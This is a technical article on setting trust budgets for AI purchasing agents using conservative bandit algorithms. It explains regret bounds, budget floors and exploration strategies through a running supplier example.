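# Setting trust budgets for AI agents with conservative exploration guarantees

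## Trust as a loss an agent agrees to risk

A trust budget caps the total loss an agent may incur by dealing with parties whose behaviour it does not yet know. The mathematics comes from conservative exploration, a branch of machine learning that studies how a learner can try unfamiliar options while keeping its earnings close to those of a familiar, safe one. This matters for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a person or a company with little supervision) because they can buy things, hand work to one another and pay for results. An agent has to deal with unfamiliar partners to find better ones, but if it deals with anybody, it will eventually pay for something that never arrives.

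Suppose a purchasing agent must buy one batch of parts in every round. An established supplier delivers a batch worth 0.5 to the agent, on a scale where 1 is the best batch anyone could deliver. An unknown seller, perhaps also software, wants payment in advance, and its batch may be worth anything from 0 to 1. The supplier is the baseline, the option whose payoff the agent already knows, and the unknown seller is the counterpart. A trial is a round in which the agent prepays the counterpart instead of buying from the supplier.

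The worst a counterpart can do in one trial is take the money and send nothing, which leaves the agent 0.5 short of what the supplier would have delivered. That 0.5 is the deal's exploitable trust, the most the counterpart could make the agent lose relative to the baseline. It depends on the terms of the deal, not on the counterpart's character. If the agent buys half the order from the supplier, exploitable trust falls to 0.25. If it prepays for ten batches, exploitable trust rises to 5.

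The trust budget does the same accounting over many rounds. Suppose the agent may fall at most 10 behind the supplier in total. Before each trial it adds the exploitable trust of that trial to its shortfall so far, and it goes ahead only if the sum stays within 10. A batch worth 0.2 uses up 0.3 of the budget, and a batch worth 0.8 puts 0.3 back. (Some schemes measure the shortfall against a fixed share of the supplier's total and not the whole of it, but the bookkeeping is the same.)

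### Believing a seller and being exposed to one

Defining trust as a loss an agent agrees to risk departs from ordinary usage. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, separates two senses of trust. Reliability trust is one party's estimate of the probability that another will do what the first party's welfare depends on. Decision trust is the willingness to depend on somebody in a particular situation, given what could go wrong. Jøsang's example is an old, fraying rope. Most people would refuse to climb down it from a third-floor window in a fire drill. In a real fire they would use it because the alternatives are worse, even though their estimate of the rope's reliability is the same.

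The gap also runs in the other direction, which matters more for a purchasing agent. Suppose the agent believes there is a 95% chance that a seller is honest. An honest seller always delivers a batch worth 1, and a dishonest one never delivers. Prepaying for one batch then has an expected value of 0.95, almost twice the supplier's 0.5. Prepaying for a thousand batches at once has the same expected value per batch, but carries a 5% chance of ending up 500 behind the supplier. If the agent orders one batch at a time, it discovers the fraud after losing only 0.5. The same belief about the seller can therefore expose the agent to very different losses, depending on how much it orders at once.

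In *Analysing the Relationship between Risk and Trust*, Jøsang and Lo Presti tried to put this into a formula. They point out that a risk-neutral agent would enter any deal with a positive expected gain, while real people also consider how much they can afford to lose. As an illustration, they let the share of its capital that an agent will stake be $p^{\lambda/G}$, where $p$ is the estimated chance of success, $G$ is the gain per unit staked and $\lambda$ measures caution. If $\lambda = 10$ and the deal either doubles the stake or loses it, an agent 90% sure of success stakes only about 35% of its capital, despite an expected gain of 80% on the stake. At even odds, it stakes about 0.1%.

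In that model the cap still rises with $p$, whereas a trust budget holds whatever the agent believes. An agent gets $p$ from a seller's record, and a seller can build up a good record in order to exploit it later. The agent uses its belief to decide whether a trial is worth making, and the budget limits how much it can lose if the belief is wrong.

Recent writing on AI agents mostly leans towards the second sense. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) draws on Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's older definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) treats depending on another autonomous agent as a gamble, distinct from any assessment of how trustworthy that agent is. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures trust by behaviour, as a drop in costly checking. Jøsang reports a sceptical view from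 the economist Oliver Williamson, who argued that trust adds nothing to an economic model that already has reliability, utility and risk. Jøsang disagrees, but Williamson's objection doesn't undermine a trust budget, because payoffs and losses define the budget completely.

### The multi-armed bandit

The multi-armed bandit is the standard model of learning by trying things. Slivkins explains in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) that the name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently. In each of $T$ rounds, a learner picks one option, or arm, and collects a reward. The goal is to maximize total reward, but the learner can only find out whether an arm is poor by pulling it, and each pull of a poor arm gives up reward that a better one would have provided. Slivkins lists procurement among the applications.

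Regret measures how well the learner did. Write $x_{t,i}$ for what arm $i$ would pay in round $t$, and $a_t$ for the arm the learner chose. Then

$$R_T = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{t,i} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{t,a_t},$$

the gap between the learner's total and the total of the best single arm in hindsight. Baseline regret replaces the best arm with the safe one. For the purchasing agent it is $0.5\,T$ minus whatever the agent earned, and it goes negative when the agent does better than the supplier would have done.

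An agent that tries each option once and stays with the winner can get stuck with the worse option. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give an example that could also describe the purchasing problem. One option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. A greedy learner samples both once and then always takes whichever has the higher average. With probability 1/4, the better option pays nothing on its first try. Its average is then 0, so the learner never goes back to it and gives up an average of 0.25 per round from then on.

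The cure is to keep trying an option until the evidence against it is good, which takes many trials. After $n$ trials, the confidence interval in Slivkins's textbook extends $\sqrt{2 \ln T / n}$ on either side of the observed average. With a thousand rounds to play, a seller whose batches average 0.75 needs roughly 220 trials before the bottom of that interval rises above the supplier's 0.5. A seller who averages 0.25 needs about as many before the top of the interval drops below 0.5, and over those trials the agent loses about 55 in total reward compared with using the supplier. Sharper intervals reduce these numbers but cannot eliminate the loss. Foster and Rakhlin show that with $A$ options, every algorithm suffers regret of order $\sqrt{AT}$ on some problem.

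A protected default makes this a theory of trust budgets. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical company, Zonlex, that wants to test new versions of its web page but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below the current page's revenue. The current page is the default arm, and the learner's total must stay above a fixed share of the default's total. In purchasing, the default arm is the supplier, each other arm is the decision to trust a particular counterpart, and the constraint is the limit on loss. The limit has to hold in every round. If it applied only at the end, an agent could lose heavily in the first month and earn the money back by the twelfth, but the company could run out of cash in the second.

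### Steady sellers, treacherous sellers and what the agent gets to see

So far, each seller has behaved like a slot machine, with rewards drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Bandit theorists call these stochastic rewards. Adversarial rewards can instead follow any sequence, including one designed to fool the learner. In Wu and colleagues' version, the adversary knows the learner's full strategy but not the outcomes of its random choices.

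Three example sellers show the difference over a thousand rounds. The steady seller's batches are always worth 0.75, the fraud's are always worth 0, and the turncoat's are worth 0.75 for the first twenty rounds and 0 afterwards. Each cell gives baseline regret first and regret second.

| Policy | Steady seller | Fraud | Turncoat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always buy from the supplier | 0 / 250 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
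| Always prepay the seller | −250 / 0 | 500 / 500 | 485 / 485 |
| Prepay 20 times, then commit to the better option | −250 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 485 / 485 |
| Prepay as long as a trust budget of 10 allows | −250 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |

Trying first and committing afterwards works reasonably well if rewards are stochastic (Slivkins proves that its regret grows only as $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors). Against the turncoat it does exactly as badly as blind trust, because the agent had decided to commit after twenty good rounds and the turncoat supplies them. The budget applies even if the agent is convinced, so it stops the agent thirty rounds into the betrayal, when the shortfall reaches 10.

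The model must also specify what the agent observes. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the payoff of the option it chose, so an agent that buys from the supplier today learns nothing about what the unknown seller would have sent. Under full information, it sees what every option would have paid, like an investor who buys one stock and can look up the closing prices of all the others. A purchasing agent would come close to full information if other buyers published verified reports on every delivery. Foster and Rakhlin attribute the greedy learner's failure to bandit feedback alone, since the greedy rule works well when every reward is visible. How much a learner gives up for safety also depends on the feedback. Summarizing earlier results, Wu and colleagues note that a learner with full information can hold its baseline regret to a constant while giving up almost nothing else, and that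 this quickly stops being true under bandit feedback.

### The security level

The supplier's 0.5 does not depend on anything the unknown seller does. Many dealings offer no such refuge, because even the cautious move has a payoff that the counterpart can influence. Game theory has a general notion for this case, the security level or minimax value: the highest expected payoff an agent can guarantee itself whatever the counterpart does. In symbols,

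$$v = \max_{\sigma}\, \min_{\tau}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(\sigma,\tau)\,],$$

where $\sigma$ is the agent's strategy, which may involve randomising, $\tau$ is the counterpart's, and $u$ is the agent's payoff.

Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, work with a small version of the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can bring down a stag together but either can settle for lesser game alone. The agent's payoffs are:

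| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The agent is guaranteed a payoff of at least 0 if it cooperates and at least 1/4 if it defects. Mixing does not help, because an agent that cooperates with probability $q$ is guaranteed only $(1-q)/4$. The security level is therefore 1/4, and cooperating for one round risks that 1/4 for a chance at a payoff 3/4 above the security level.

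Their Prisoner's Dilemma has the same security level and amount at risk as the Stag Hunt, but mutual cooperation yields only 3/4, and a counterpart that exploits a cooperator gets 1. A counterpart that expects cooperation does best to cooperate in the Stag Hunt, but to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma if a single round is considered alone. Exploitable trust doesn't capture this difference because it measures how much the counterpart could take, regardless of whether it has an incentive to do so.

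In the purchasing example, the baseline and the security level are both 0.5. They differ in the Stag Hunt, where defecting yields 3/4 against a cooperative hunter, of which only 1/4 is certain. Promising to stay close to "what playing safe would have earned" is therefore a stronger commitment for an agent than promising to stay close to its security level.

### Two guarantees

An agent with a trust budget needs two kinds of guarantee. A loss guarantee bounds how much the agent can lose, and a learning guarantee bounds how much opportunity it forgoes by being cautious. Buying from the supplier forever has a perfect loss guarantee but no learning guarantee, as the 250 in the top row of the table shows.

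In Foster and Rakhlin's example, a seller delivers 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. Each good delivery adds 0.5 to the agent's budget, and each failure removes 0.5. If the seller delivers with probability $p > 1/2$, the chance that bad luck ever empties a budget of $B$ is $((1-p)/p)^{2B}$. At $p = 3/4$, an agent with a budget of 0.5, enough for one total loss, abandons the good seller one time in three. With a budget of 2.5, that happens about once in 243 times. The agent is much more likely to abandon a seller who is only slightly better than the supplier. At $p = 0.55$, a budget of 2.5 runs out 37% of the time, though the agent then forgoes only 0.05 per round on average.

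These figures hold for a seller whose deliveries are independent draws. The learning guarantee depends on that assumption, but the loss guarantee doesn't, because the agent counts every trial at its worst possible outcome before making it. If a seller botches its first twenty orders and delivers perfect batches afterwards, an agent with a budget of 10 runs out on the twentieth order. Over a thousand rounds its regret is 490, even though it never fell more than 10 behind the supplier.

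Both guarantees also depend on where the budget comes from. An agent can give up a fixed share of its safe income, so that each purchase from the supplier allows a little more exploration. It can set aside a fixed sum at the start and stop making trials once it is used up. Or it can stake only what earlier cooperation has earned above the security level, plus perhaps a small initial allowance, which Roman and colleagues call risk capital.

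## Risking a fixed share of safe income

An agent that may give up a tenth of its safe income has to earn some of that income first. Wu and colleagues express the limit as a floor under the agent's running total. Write $x_{s,a_s}$ for the payoff of the option the agent chose in round $s$, and $x_{s,0}$ for what the baseline would have paid. Then the rule is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} x_{s,a_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{t} x_{s,0} \qquad \text{for every } t = 1,\dots,n,$$

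where $n$ is the number of rounds and $\alpha$ is the share of baseline income the agent may give up. The budget measures how far the agent is from breaking the rule:

$$Z_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} x_{s,a_s} - (1-\alpha)\sum_{s=1}^{t} x_{s,0}.$$

The purchasing agent's supplier delivers 0.5 a round. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each purchase from the supplier adds 0.05 to the budget. A prepaid batch that never arrives removes 0.45, and a perfect batch adds 0.55. The agent therefore has to buy from the supplier nine times before it can risk one total loss. If the tenth batch never arrives, the budget returns to zero and the agent needs nine more purchases from the supplier before the next trial. In general, one worst-case trial requires $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ baseline rounds.

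This kind of budget grows with the agent's history. After a thousand rounds the agent may be 50 behind the supplier, and after ten thousand, 500 behind. The floor would let it prepay the same fraudulent seller every tenth round forever, whereas a fixed budget of 10 would stop it after twenty losses. Because the floor limits only the rate of loss, the agent also needs a learning rule that drops bad sellers.

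A company could respect such a floor without any theory. If Zonlex, the hypothetical web company, showed new pages to 10% of its visitors, it would keep at least 90% of its revenue even if the new pages earned nothing. Wu and colleagues object that two pages may differ so little that the test takes too long, and that a company that stops early may miss an improvement. The share also stays at 10% when a new page is plainly doing well, although by then the company could show new pages to many more visitors and remain above the floor.

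### Saving up before exploring

The naive alternative is to save first and explore later. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst, and they analyse it mainly as a standard to beat. The agent buys from the supplier for $t_0$ rounds and then hands over to UCB ("upper confidence bound"), a standard algorithm that always picks the option whose confidence interval reaches highest. With $K$ options besides the baseline, UCB has a worst-case regret $R_{\text{worst}}$ of order $\sqrt{Kn}$, up to logarithmic factors. The floor is safe from then on if the savings cover that worst case:

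$$t\mu_0 - R_{\text{worst}} \ge (1-\alpha)\,t\mu_0,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the baseline's average payoff. Solving for $t$ gives $t_0 = R_{\text{worst}}/(\alpha\mu_0)$.

If some seller is better than the supplier by a fixed amount, each of those $t_0$ rounds adds that amount to the regret. The total is of order $R_{\text{worst}}/(\alpha\mu_0)$, so the floor multiplies the regret by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 for the purchasing agent. BudgetFirst saves enough for the hardest problem UCB could meet, but most problems are easier. It also ignores any reward UCB earns while exploring.

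### Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues' main algorithm, Conservative UCB, starts exploring as soon as it can afford a single trial. Each round has four steps.

1. For each seller $i$, compute a confidence interval that extends $\sqrt{\psi/N_i}$ on either side of the average payoff so far. Here $N_i$ is the number of trials with that seller, and $\psi$ grows with the logarithm of $N_i$. Average payoffs cannot be negative, so the lower end stops at 0.
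2. Take the option with the highest upper end as the candidate.
3. Estimate pessimistically what the budget would be after a trial with the candidate.
4. If the estimate is at least 0, make the trial. Otherwise play the baseline.

The estimate in step 3 is

$$\xi_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\lambda_{a_s}(t) + \lambda_{J}(t) - (1-\alpha)\mu_0 t,$$

where $J$ is the candidate and $\lambda_i(t)$ is the lower end of option $i$'s interval in round $t$ (for the supplier, simply $\mu_0$). A seller the agent has never tried might be excellent or worthless. Its upper end is as high as it can be, which makes it a candidate at once, and its lower end is 0, so the agent must have enough in the budget for a total loss.

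The sum uses the current lower ends, even for old trials. A seller's first ten deliveries may count for nothing when they arrive, but for half a batch each after a few hundred more deliveries have narrowed the interval. Once the lower end passes $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$, or 0.45 in the example, further trials with that seller add to the budget, and the agent no longer needs income from the supplier to cover them.

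For stochastic payoffs, Wu and colleagues apply this floor to the average payoffs of the options the agent chose, not to the payoffs it received. They guarantee the floor with probability $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number the user picks. A seller who averages 0.75 counts as 0.75 even in a round when nothing arrives. This is reasonable for judging the agent's choices separately from its luck, but less reassuring to a company that pays its bills out of what it receives.

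With the same probability, the regret is

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}\right).$$

$L$ is the value of $\psi$ after $n$ trials. In the simplest version it is about $2\ln(Kn^3/\delta)$, so it grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The first term is the regret ordinary UCB would have anyway. The second is the extra regret from enforcing the floor, which is added to the first term rather than multiplying it as in BudgetFirst. Halving $\alpha$ doubles the second term and doesn't change the first.

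### Counting the forced rounds

The second term comes from bounding how often the agent has to fall back on the supplier. Consider the last round in which this happens. The test has just failed, so the $\alpha\mu_0$ that each of $N_0$ earlier purchases from the supplier put into the budget must come to less than the trials have used up:

$$\alpha\mu_0 N_0 \;<\; (1-\alpha)\mu_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} N_i\big((1-\alpha)\mu_0 - \lambda_i\big).$$

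The first term on the right is the current candidate, counted as a total loss. We still need to show that no seller can use up much.

Let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between seller $i$'s average and the best option's average. UCB tries a seller at most about $4L/\Delta_i^2$ times before the upper end of its confidence interval drops below the best option's average, so a bad seller can use up only an amount of order $L/\Delta_i$. The agent may keep using a good seller forever, but the lower end of that seller's interval gradually approaches its true average. If the seller averages 0.75, each trial actually adds 0.30 to the budget, while the allowance for uncertainty over $N$ trials grows only as $\sqrt{LN}$. The seller's estimated total contribution is therefore negative at first and later becomes positive, and the largest estimated shortfall is of order $L/0.30$.

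Dividing these amounts by $\alpha\mu_0$ gives the number of forced rounds. Each forced round loses $\Delta_0$, the gap between the supplier and the best option. In the worst case, $\Delta_0$ cancels against the gaps in the denominators, which leaves $KL/(\alpha\mu_0)$. The penalty can be far smaller if the supplier is nearly as good as the best seller and the other sellers are plainly bad. The forced rounds then lose almost nothing, even when $\alpha$ is very small.

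No algorithm can avoid the added term. Wu and colleagues prove that any algorithm that respects the floor has, on some problem, an expected regret of at least $K/(51.5\,\alpha\mu_0)$ or $\sqrt{Kn}/7.2$, whichever is larger, provided that $\mu_0$ is not too close to 0 or 1. The proof compares a world where all $K$ sellers are worse than the supplier by $\Delta$ with a world where one seller is better by $\Delta$. With noise of variance 1, the agent needs at least $1/(4\Delta^2)$ trials with a seller to tell the worlds apart, and it has to check all $K$. If every seller is bad, checking loses at least $K/(4\Delta)$, but the floor lets the agent lose at most $\alpha\mu_0 n$. When $\Delta$ is below $K/(4\alpha\mu_0 n)$, the agent therefore cannot check them all without breaking the floor. It then misses the better seller if there is one, and when $\Delta$ is just below that threshold, losing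 $\Delta$ a round over $n$ rounds adds up to about $K/(4\alpha\mu_0)$.

Conservative UCB therefore matches the lower bound up to constants and the factor $L$. *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later improved the lower bound by calculating how much budget a learner needs and how much it can get from running the baseline. Wu and colleagues' lower-bound proof uses the floor only in the final round, so enforcing it in every round does not worsen the order of the worst-case regret, although in their simulations an algorithm that was free to overspend early still did better. The bound also shows that if $\alpha$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the total allowance stays constant however long the agent runs, and the penalty grows as fast as $n$.

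### A supplier of uncertain worth

So far the agent has known exactly what its supplier is worth. If it doesn't, the test has to assume that the sellers are as bad as they might be and that the supplier is as good as it might be. Conservative UCB replaces $\mu_0$ with $\theta_0$, the upper end of the supplier's own confidence interval:

$$\xi'_t = \sum_{i=1}^{K} N_i\lambda_i + \lambda_J + \big(N_0 - (1-\alpha)t\big)\,\theta_0.$$

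The bracket is negative while the supplier has received less than a $1-\alpha$ share of the orders, so a high $\theta_0$ makes the test harder to pass. Once the supplier has received that share, the floor holds whatever the supplier's value. The regret is still of the same order because each forced round also provides another observation of the supplier.

The double pessimism can still be wasteful. In *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, Cheng (2026) considers a candidate that is identical to the baseline. Suppose the agent knows only that both are worth between 0.3 and 0.7. The test subtracts 90% of the baseline's highest value from the candidate's lowest, which gives $0.3 - 0.63 = -0.33$, so it counts a loss of 0.33 against the agent for a choice that cannot lose anything. Cheng directly bounds the difference between the candidate and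 90% of the baseline, which here is at least $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$ in the agent's favour. The improvement is large when the same unknown affects both payoffs, such as how useful a part will be regardless of who delivers it. It should be smaller when the main unknown is whether a stranger is honest.

Cheng also rechecks old entries in the budget as evidence comes in, and keeps the higher of the old and new figures. This mattered more than the tighter comparison for a learner whose only records came from the baseline. In simulations, the learner fell back on the baseline in 92% of rounds with the comparison alone, and in 12% once rechecking was added. An agent that has only ever bought from one supplier also starts with records from the baseline alone.

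### Counting only what has arrived

A confidence interval around past deliveries guarantees nothing if the seller can change what it sends. For adversarial payoffs, Wu and colleagues drop the intervals from the budget test and count what the agent has actually received. The agent runs any standard algorithm for adversarial bandits but follows its suggestion only if

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} x_{s,a_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\mu_0 t,$$

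which means that the floor would hold even if this round paid zero. Otherwise it plays the baseline, whose payoff must be fixed and known. Under this rule the floor holds for every possible sequence of payoffs, with no failure probability.

Safety of this kind costs more in learning. Take the last forced round again and call it $\tau$. The test failed, so the agent's total is below $(1-\alpha)\mu_0\tau$. But the underlying algorithm has its own guarantee that, in the rounds it controlled, it fell at most some amount $\hat R_\tau$ behind any fixed option, and the supplier is one of those options. The two facts are compatible only if $\alpha\mu_0\tau \le \hat R_\tau + \mu_0$. The left side grows in proportion to $\tau$, whereas $\hat R_\tau$ grows as $\sqrt{K\tau}$ times a logarithmic factor $L$, so the forced rounds must come to an end. They do so by a round of order

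$$\frac{KL^2}{(\alpha\mu_0)^2},$$

and this is also the penalty in regret. The purchasing agent's factor of 20 becomes 400. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the square reflects a weakness in the algorithm, slack in the analysis or a real difficulty of the problem.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) uses the same test when payoffs are independent draws. Its method, GenCB, runs a standard bandit algorithm and overrides it whenever a payoff of zero would break the floor. The floor therefore applies with certainty to the payoffs the agent actually receives, rather than to their averages. Du and colleagues intend it for users such as a start-up in debt, which cannot accept any chance of missing its minimum earnings. The rule also avoids some needless caution, because a lower confidence bound undervalues payoffs the agent has already received.

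The penalty for GenCB does not grow with the number of rounds, and it scales as $1/\alpha$, up to logarithms. The test is the same for steady and treacherous sellers, so an agent can apply it without knowing which kind it faces. However, zero must be the worst possible payoff from a trial. If the agent could lose more than the missing batch, for example because a faulty part damages a machine, the test would allow trials that break the floor.

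Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, keep the floor on averages but make the test less pessimistic. They simulated a version of Conservative UCB that was given its true budget, and its regret was almost the same as plain UCB's. Most of the extra regret therefore came from estimating the budget too low, not from the floor itself. Their test adds up the payoffs from all trials and subtracts a single allowance for luck, which grows as $\sqrt{m}$ after $m$ trials. Conservative UCB subtracts a separate allowance for each seller, and these total about $\sqrt{K}$ times as much if the agent has tried $K$ sellers equally often.

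Garcelon and colleagues also change what the agent does when its top candidate is too risky. Conservative UCB goes back to the baseline, while their algorithm picks the most promising option the budget can cover. They prove only the same order of regret as before for these two changes, so the evidence of improvement comes from simulations. A further variant checks the floor only on set dates, as a manager might every few days, so the agent can recover from bad trials between checks. They prove that the floor adds less regret when the checks are less frequent.

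### Learning about one seller from another

With a hundred sellers, Conservative UCB has to learn about each one separately. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) lets the agent apply what it learns about one seller to the others. Each option has $d$ measurable features, such as price, product category and years in business, and its expected payoff is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for every option. The CLUCB algorithm keeps a set of weights that are still plausible and picks the option with the highest payoff under the most favourable weights in the set. It then checks that choice against the budget using the least favourable weights.

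If a newcomer resembles sellers the agent has already tried, its worst plausible payoff may be well above zero before the first trial, so the budget allows more trials. The number of forced rounds is of order $d^2/\alpha$, up to logarithms, and depends on neither the number of sellers nor the number of rounds. Purchases from the supplier are of limited help, because the agent learns what that supplier's combination of features is worth but little about other combinations. All of this assumes that the weighted sum is the right model and that a seller with an honest seller's features behaves honestly.

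### Fallbacks that don't restore the budget

In a bandit problem, a round with the supplier always adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, study problems where this can fail because the agent's actions change its situation. For example, if the supplier gives priority to regular customers, skipping one order to try a stranger may look safe within that round, but the agent then returns to the end of the queue and receives 0.3 instead of 0.5. Going back to the baseline may then fail to rebuild the budget, so the agent has to consider the situation a trial will leave it in as well as the reward it could lose during the trial.

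In this setting, the agent can't guarantee a floor on its actual reward, because even the best policy can have a run of bad luck and earn less than the baseline would have. Allowing for that luck would require slack that grows as $\sqrt{t}$. Du and colleagues avoid this problem because their baseline yields a known reward. Garcelon and colleagues instead guarantee a floor on the expected total, given the policies the agent has chosen so far. Their algorithm checks a whole policy before running it for a stretch of rounds, and runs the baseline policy if the check fails.

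The fallback can also fail because it teaches the agent nothing. In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) consider a learner that shows a person two options in each round and observes only which one the person prefers, the kind of feedback developers use to fine-tune language models. These comparisons reveal only how much better one option is than another, so a lower bound on total value can stay loose however much data the learner collects. Deb and colleagues show that CLUCB's budget test, used unchanged, can produce regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the learner knows the baseline's value exactly.

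The method scores each option by its probability of beating the best one available, which depends only on differences between options. When the learner is too uncertain to explore freely, it needs a fallback that still teaches it something. Comparing the baseline with itself would only produce a coin flip, so the learner pairs the baseline with whichever promising option would teach it most. This is safe because the floor counts only the better option in each pair. The loss from caution is again a constant that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. A purchasing agent that reports to a person could similarly always present the existing supplier's quote next to a newcomer's.

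### A floor under every round

A cumulative floor lets an agent save up income and then lose it in a single order. This doesn't show up in the bandit model, where each trial is a single batch, but real orders vary in size. After a thousand rounds with the supplier, the purchasing agent could prepay a stranger for 111 rounds' worth of parts, receive nothing, and still be above its 90% floor.

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) sets a minimum expected payoff for each round. In the usual form, the expected payoff of every choice must be at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's, and past earnings can't offset a shortfall. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) falls between per-round and cumulative minimums because it applies the minimum to each episode, which is a fixed number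 of rounds.

Under a stage-wise floor, the purchasing agent may not prepay a stranger for a whole batch, however much it has earned, because the stranger's average could be zero. If the agent can order only whole batches and has no other information about the stranger, it never learns more and always stays with the supplier. Stage-wise algorithms avoid this by blending a safe action with an exploratory one. In Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025), *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, the cautious action is $(1-\rho)$ times the baseline action plus $\rho$ times a random one, with $\rho$ small enough to keep the result above the floor. For the purchasing agent, this means ordering nine-tenths of a batch from the supplier and one-tenth from the stranger. It then risks 0.05 a round, or 0.5 over ten rounds, the same amount the cumulative floor would have let it risk on one whole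 batch.

The agent learns less from the small orders. The stranger's share of the payoff shrinks by a factor of $\rho$ while the noise stays the same, so the agent needs about $1/\rho^2$ times as many rounds to learn as much, and $\rho$ is proportional to $\alpha$. In Afsharrad and colleagues' bound, the number of cautious episodes grows as $1/\alpha^2$ if the baseline is sure to be worse than the best action by some minimum amount, and as $1/\alpha^4$ if the baseline might be the best action. The number of forced rounds in Conservative UCB grows only as $1/\alpha$. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but a strict floor seems to require many more cautious rounds under a stage-wise rule. The cautious episodes still become a negligible part of the regret as the number of rounds increases.

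Pooling experience reduces regret. Afsharrad and colleagues study $N$ agents that share observations with their neighbours in a network, which lowers their regret by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, apart from a logarithmic loss due to communication. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) studies a single learner working on many related tasks whose payoffs depend on a few common factors. The learner begins with the same kind of blending and then acts on its estimates. Its total regret grows with the square root of the number of tasks, whereas it would grow in proportion to that number if each task were learned separately. The other agents in this work are colleagues, like a company's buyers in different cities, and none of them tries to cheat.

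These stage-wise floors also apply to expected payoffs. Once a seller's lower end exceeds 0.45, the agent may order whole batches from it, any of which may still fail to arrive. If the agent must never lose a whole batch, it has to cap the exploitable trust of each deal directly, however good the seller's record is.

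## Risking a fixed total sum

Under a percentage floor, a seller who never delivers can keep taking a share of the purchasing agent's safe income for as long as the two do business. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) object to such floors for this reason. A company might prefer to cap its total losses to strangers at a fixed sum.

Any agent can keep its baseline regret below a constant by never trying anyone new. It is harder to do this while also keeping ordinary regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$, so that the average amount the agent forgoes per round shrinks towards zero. If regret is linear, growing in proportion to $T$, that average doesn't shrink. Whether the agent can avoid linear regret on a fixed budget depends mainly on what it observes.

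### When the agent sees every delivery

Suppose other buyers publish verified records, so that after each round the agent knows what every seller would have sent. A standard algorithm for this case is exponential weights, also known as Hedge, which gives each option a weight that grows exponentially with its past payoffs. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$. Because the supplier is one of the options, the agent also falls at most that far behind the supplier, but $\sqrt{T}$ grows without limit.

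*Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) shows how an ordinary learning algorithm can earn less than a very simple baseline. Two options alternate between rewards of 1 and 0, with one earning 1 whenever the other earns 0. Each earns $T/2$ over $T$ rounds, and so does an even split between them, which involves no learning. Exponential weights moves about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of its weight towards whichever option has just earned 1, and that option then earns 0 in the next round. Over $T$ rounds, the algorithm earns about $\sqrt{T}$ less than the even split.

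Slower updates reduce this loss but also delay the discovery of a better option. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that, for a class of algorithms that includes exponential weights, the product of the regret to the best option and the regret to the average of all options is at least of order $T$ in the worst case. An algorithm in that class that keeps its loss relative to the average constant therefore has linear regret to the best option in the worst case.

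Their algorithm, Phased Aggression, escapes this trade-off because it shifts towards the learner only after the baseline has proved poor. It takes any learner whose regret is at most a known number $R$ and mixes it with the baseline $D$:

$$p_t = \eta_k\, q_t + (1-\eta_k)\, D, \qquad \eta_k = \frac{2^{k-1}}{R}.$$

Here $q_t$ is the learner's allocation in round $t$ and $p_t$ is the allocation the agent actually uses. The agent can treat these weights as shares of an order or as probabilities. Phase $k$ lasts until some option has earned $2R$ more than the baseline since the phase began. The learner then restarts with twice the weight, and this repeats until it has all the weight.

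To see why the loss stays constant, compare what the agent can lose during a phase with what it must have gained by the end of one. During phase $k$ the learner falls at most $R$ behind the baseline. Only a share $\eta_k$ of the order follows the learner, so the agent falls at most $\eta_k R = 2^{k-1}$ behind. When the phase ends, the best option is $2R$ ahead of the baseline. The learner is within $R$ of the best option, so it is at least $R$ ahead of the baseline, and the agent is at least $2^{k-1}$ ahead. If the agent stops during phase $k$, its baseline regret is therefore at most

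$$2^{k-1} - \left(1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{k-2}\right) = 1.$$

The regret relative to the best option is at most $2R(\log_2 R + 1)$, because the agent falls at most $2R$ behind in each phase and there are about $\log_2 R$ phases.

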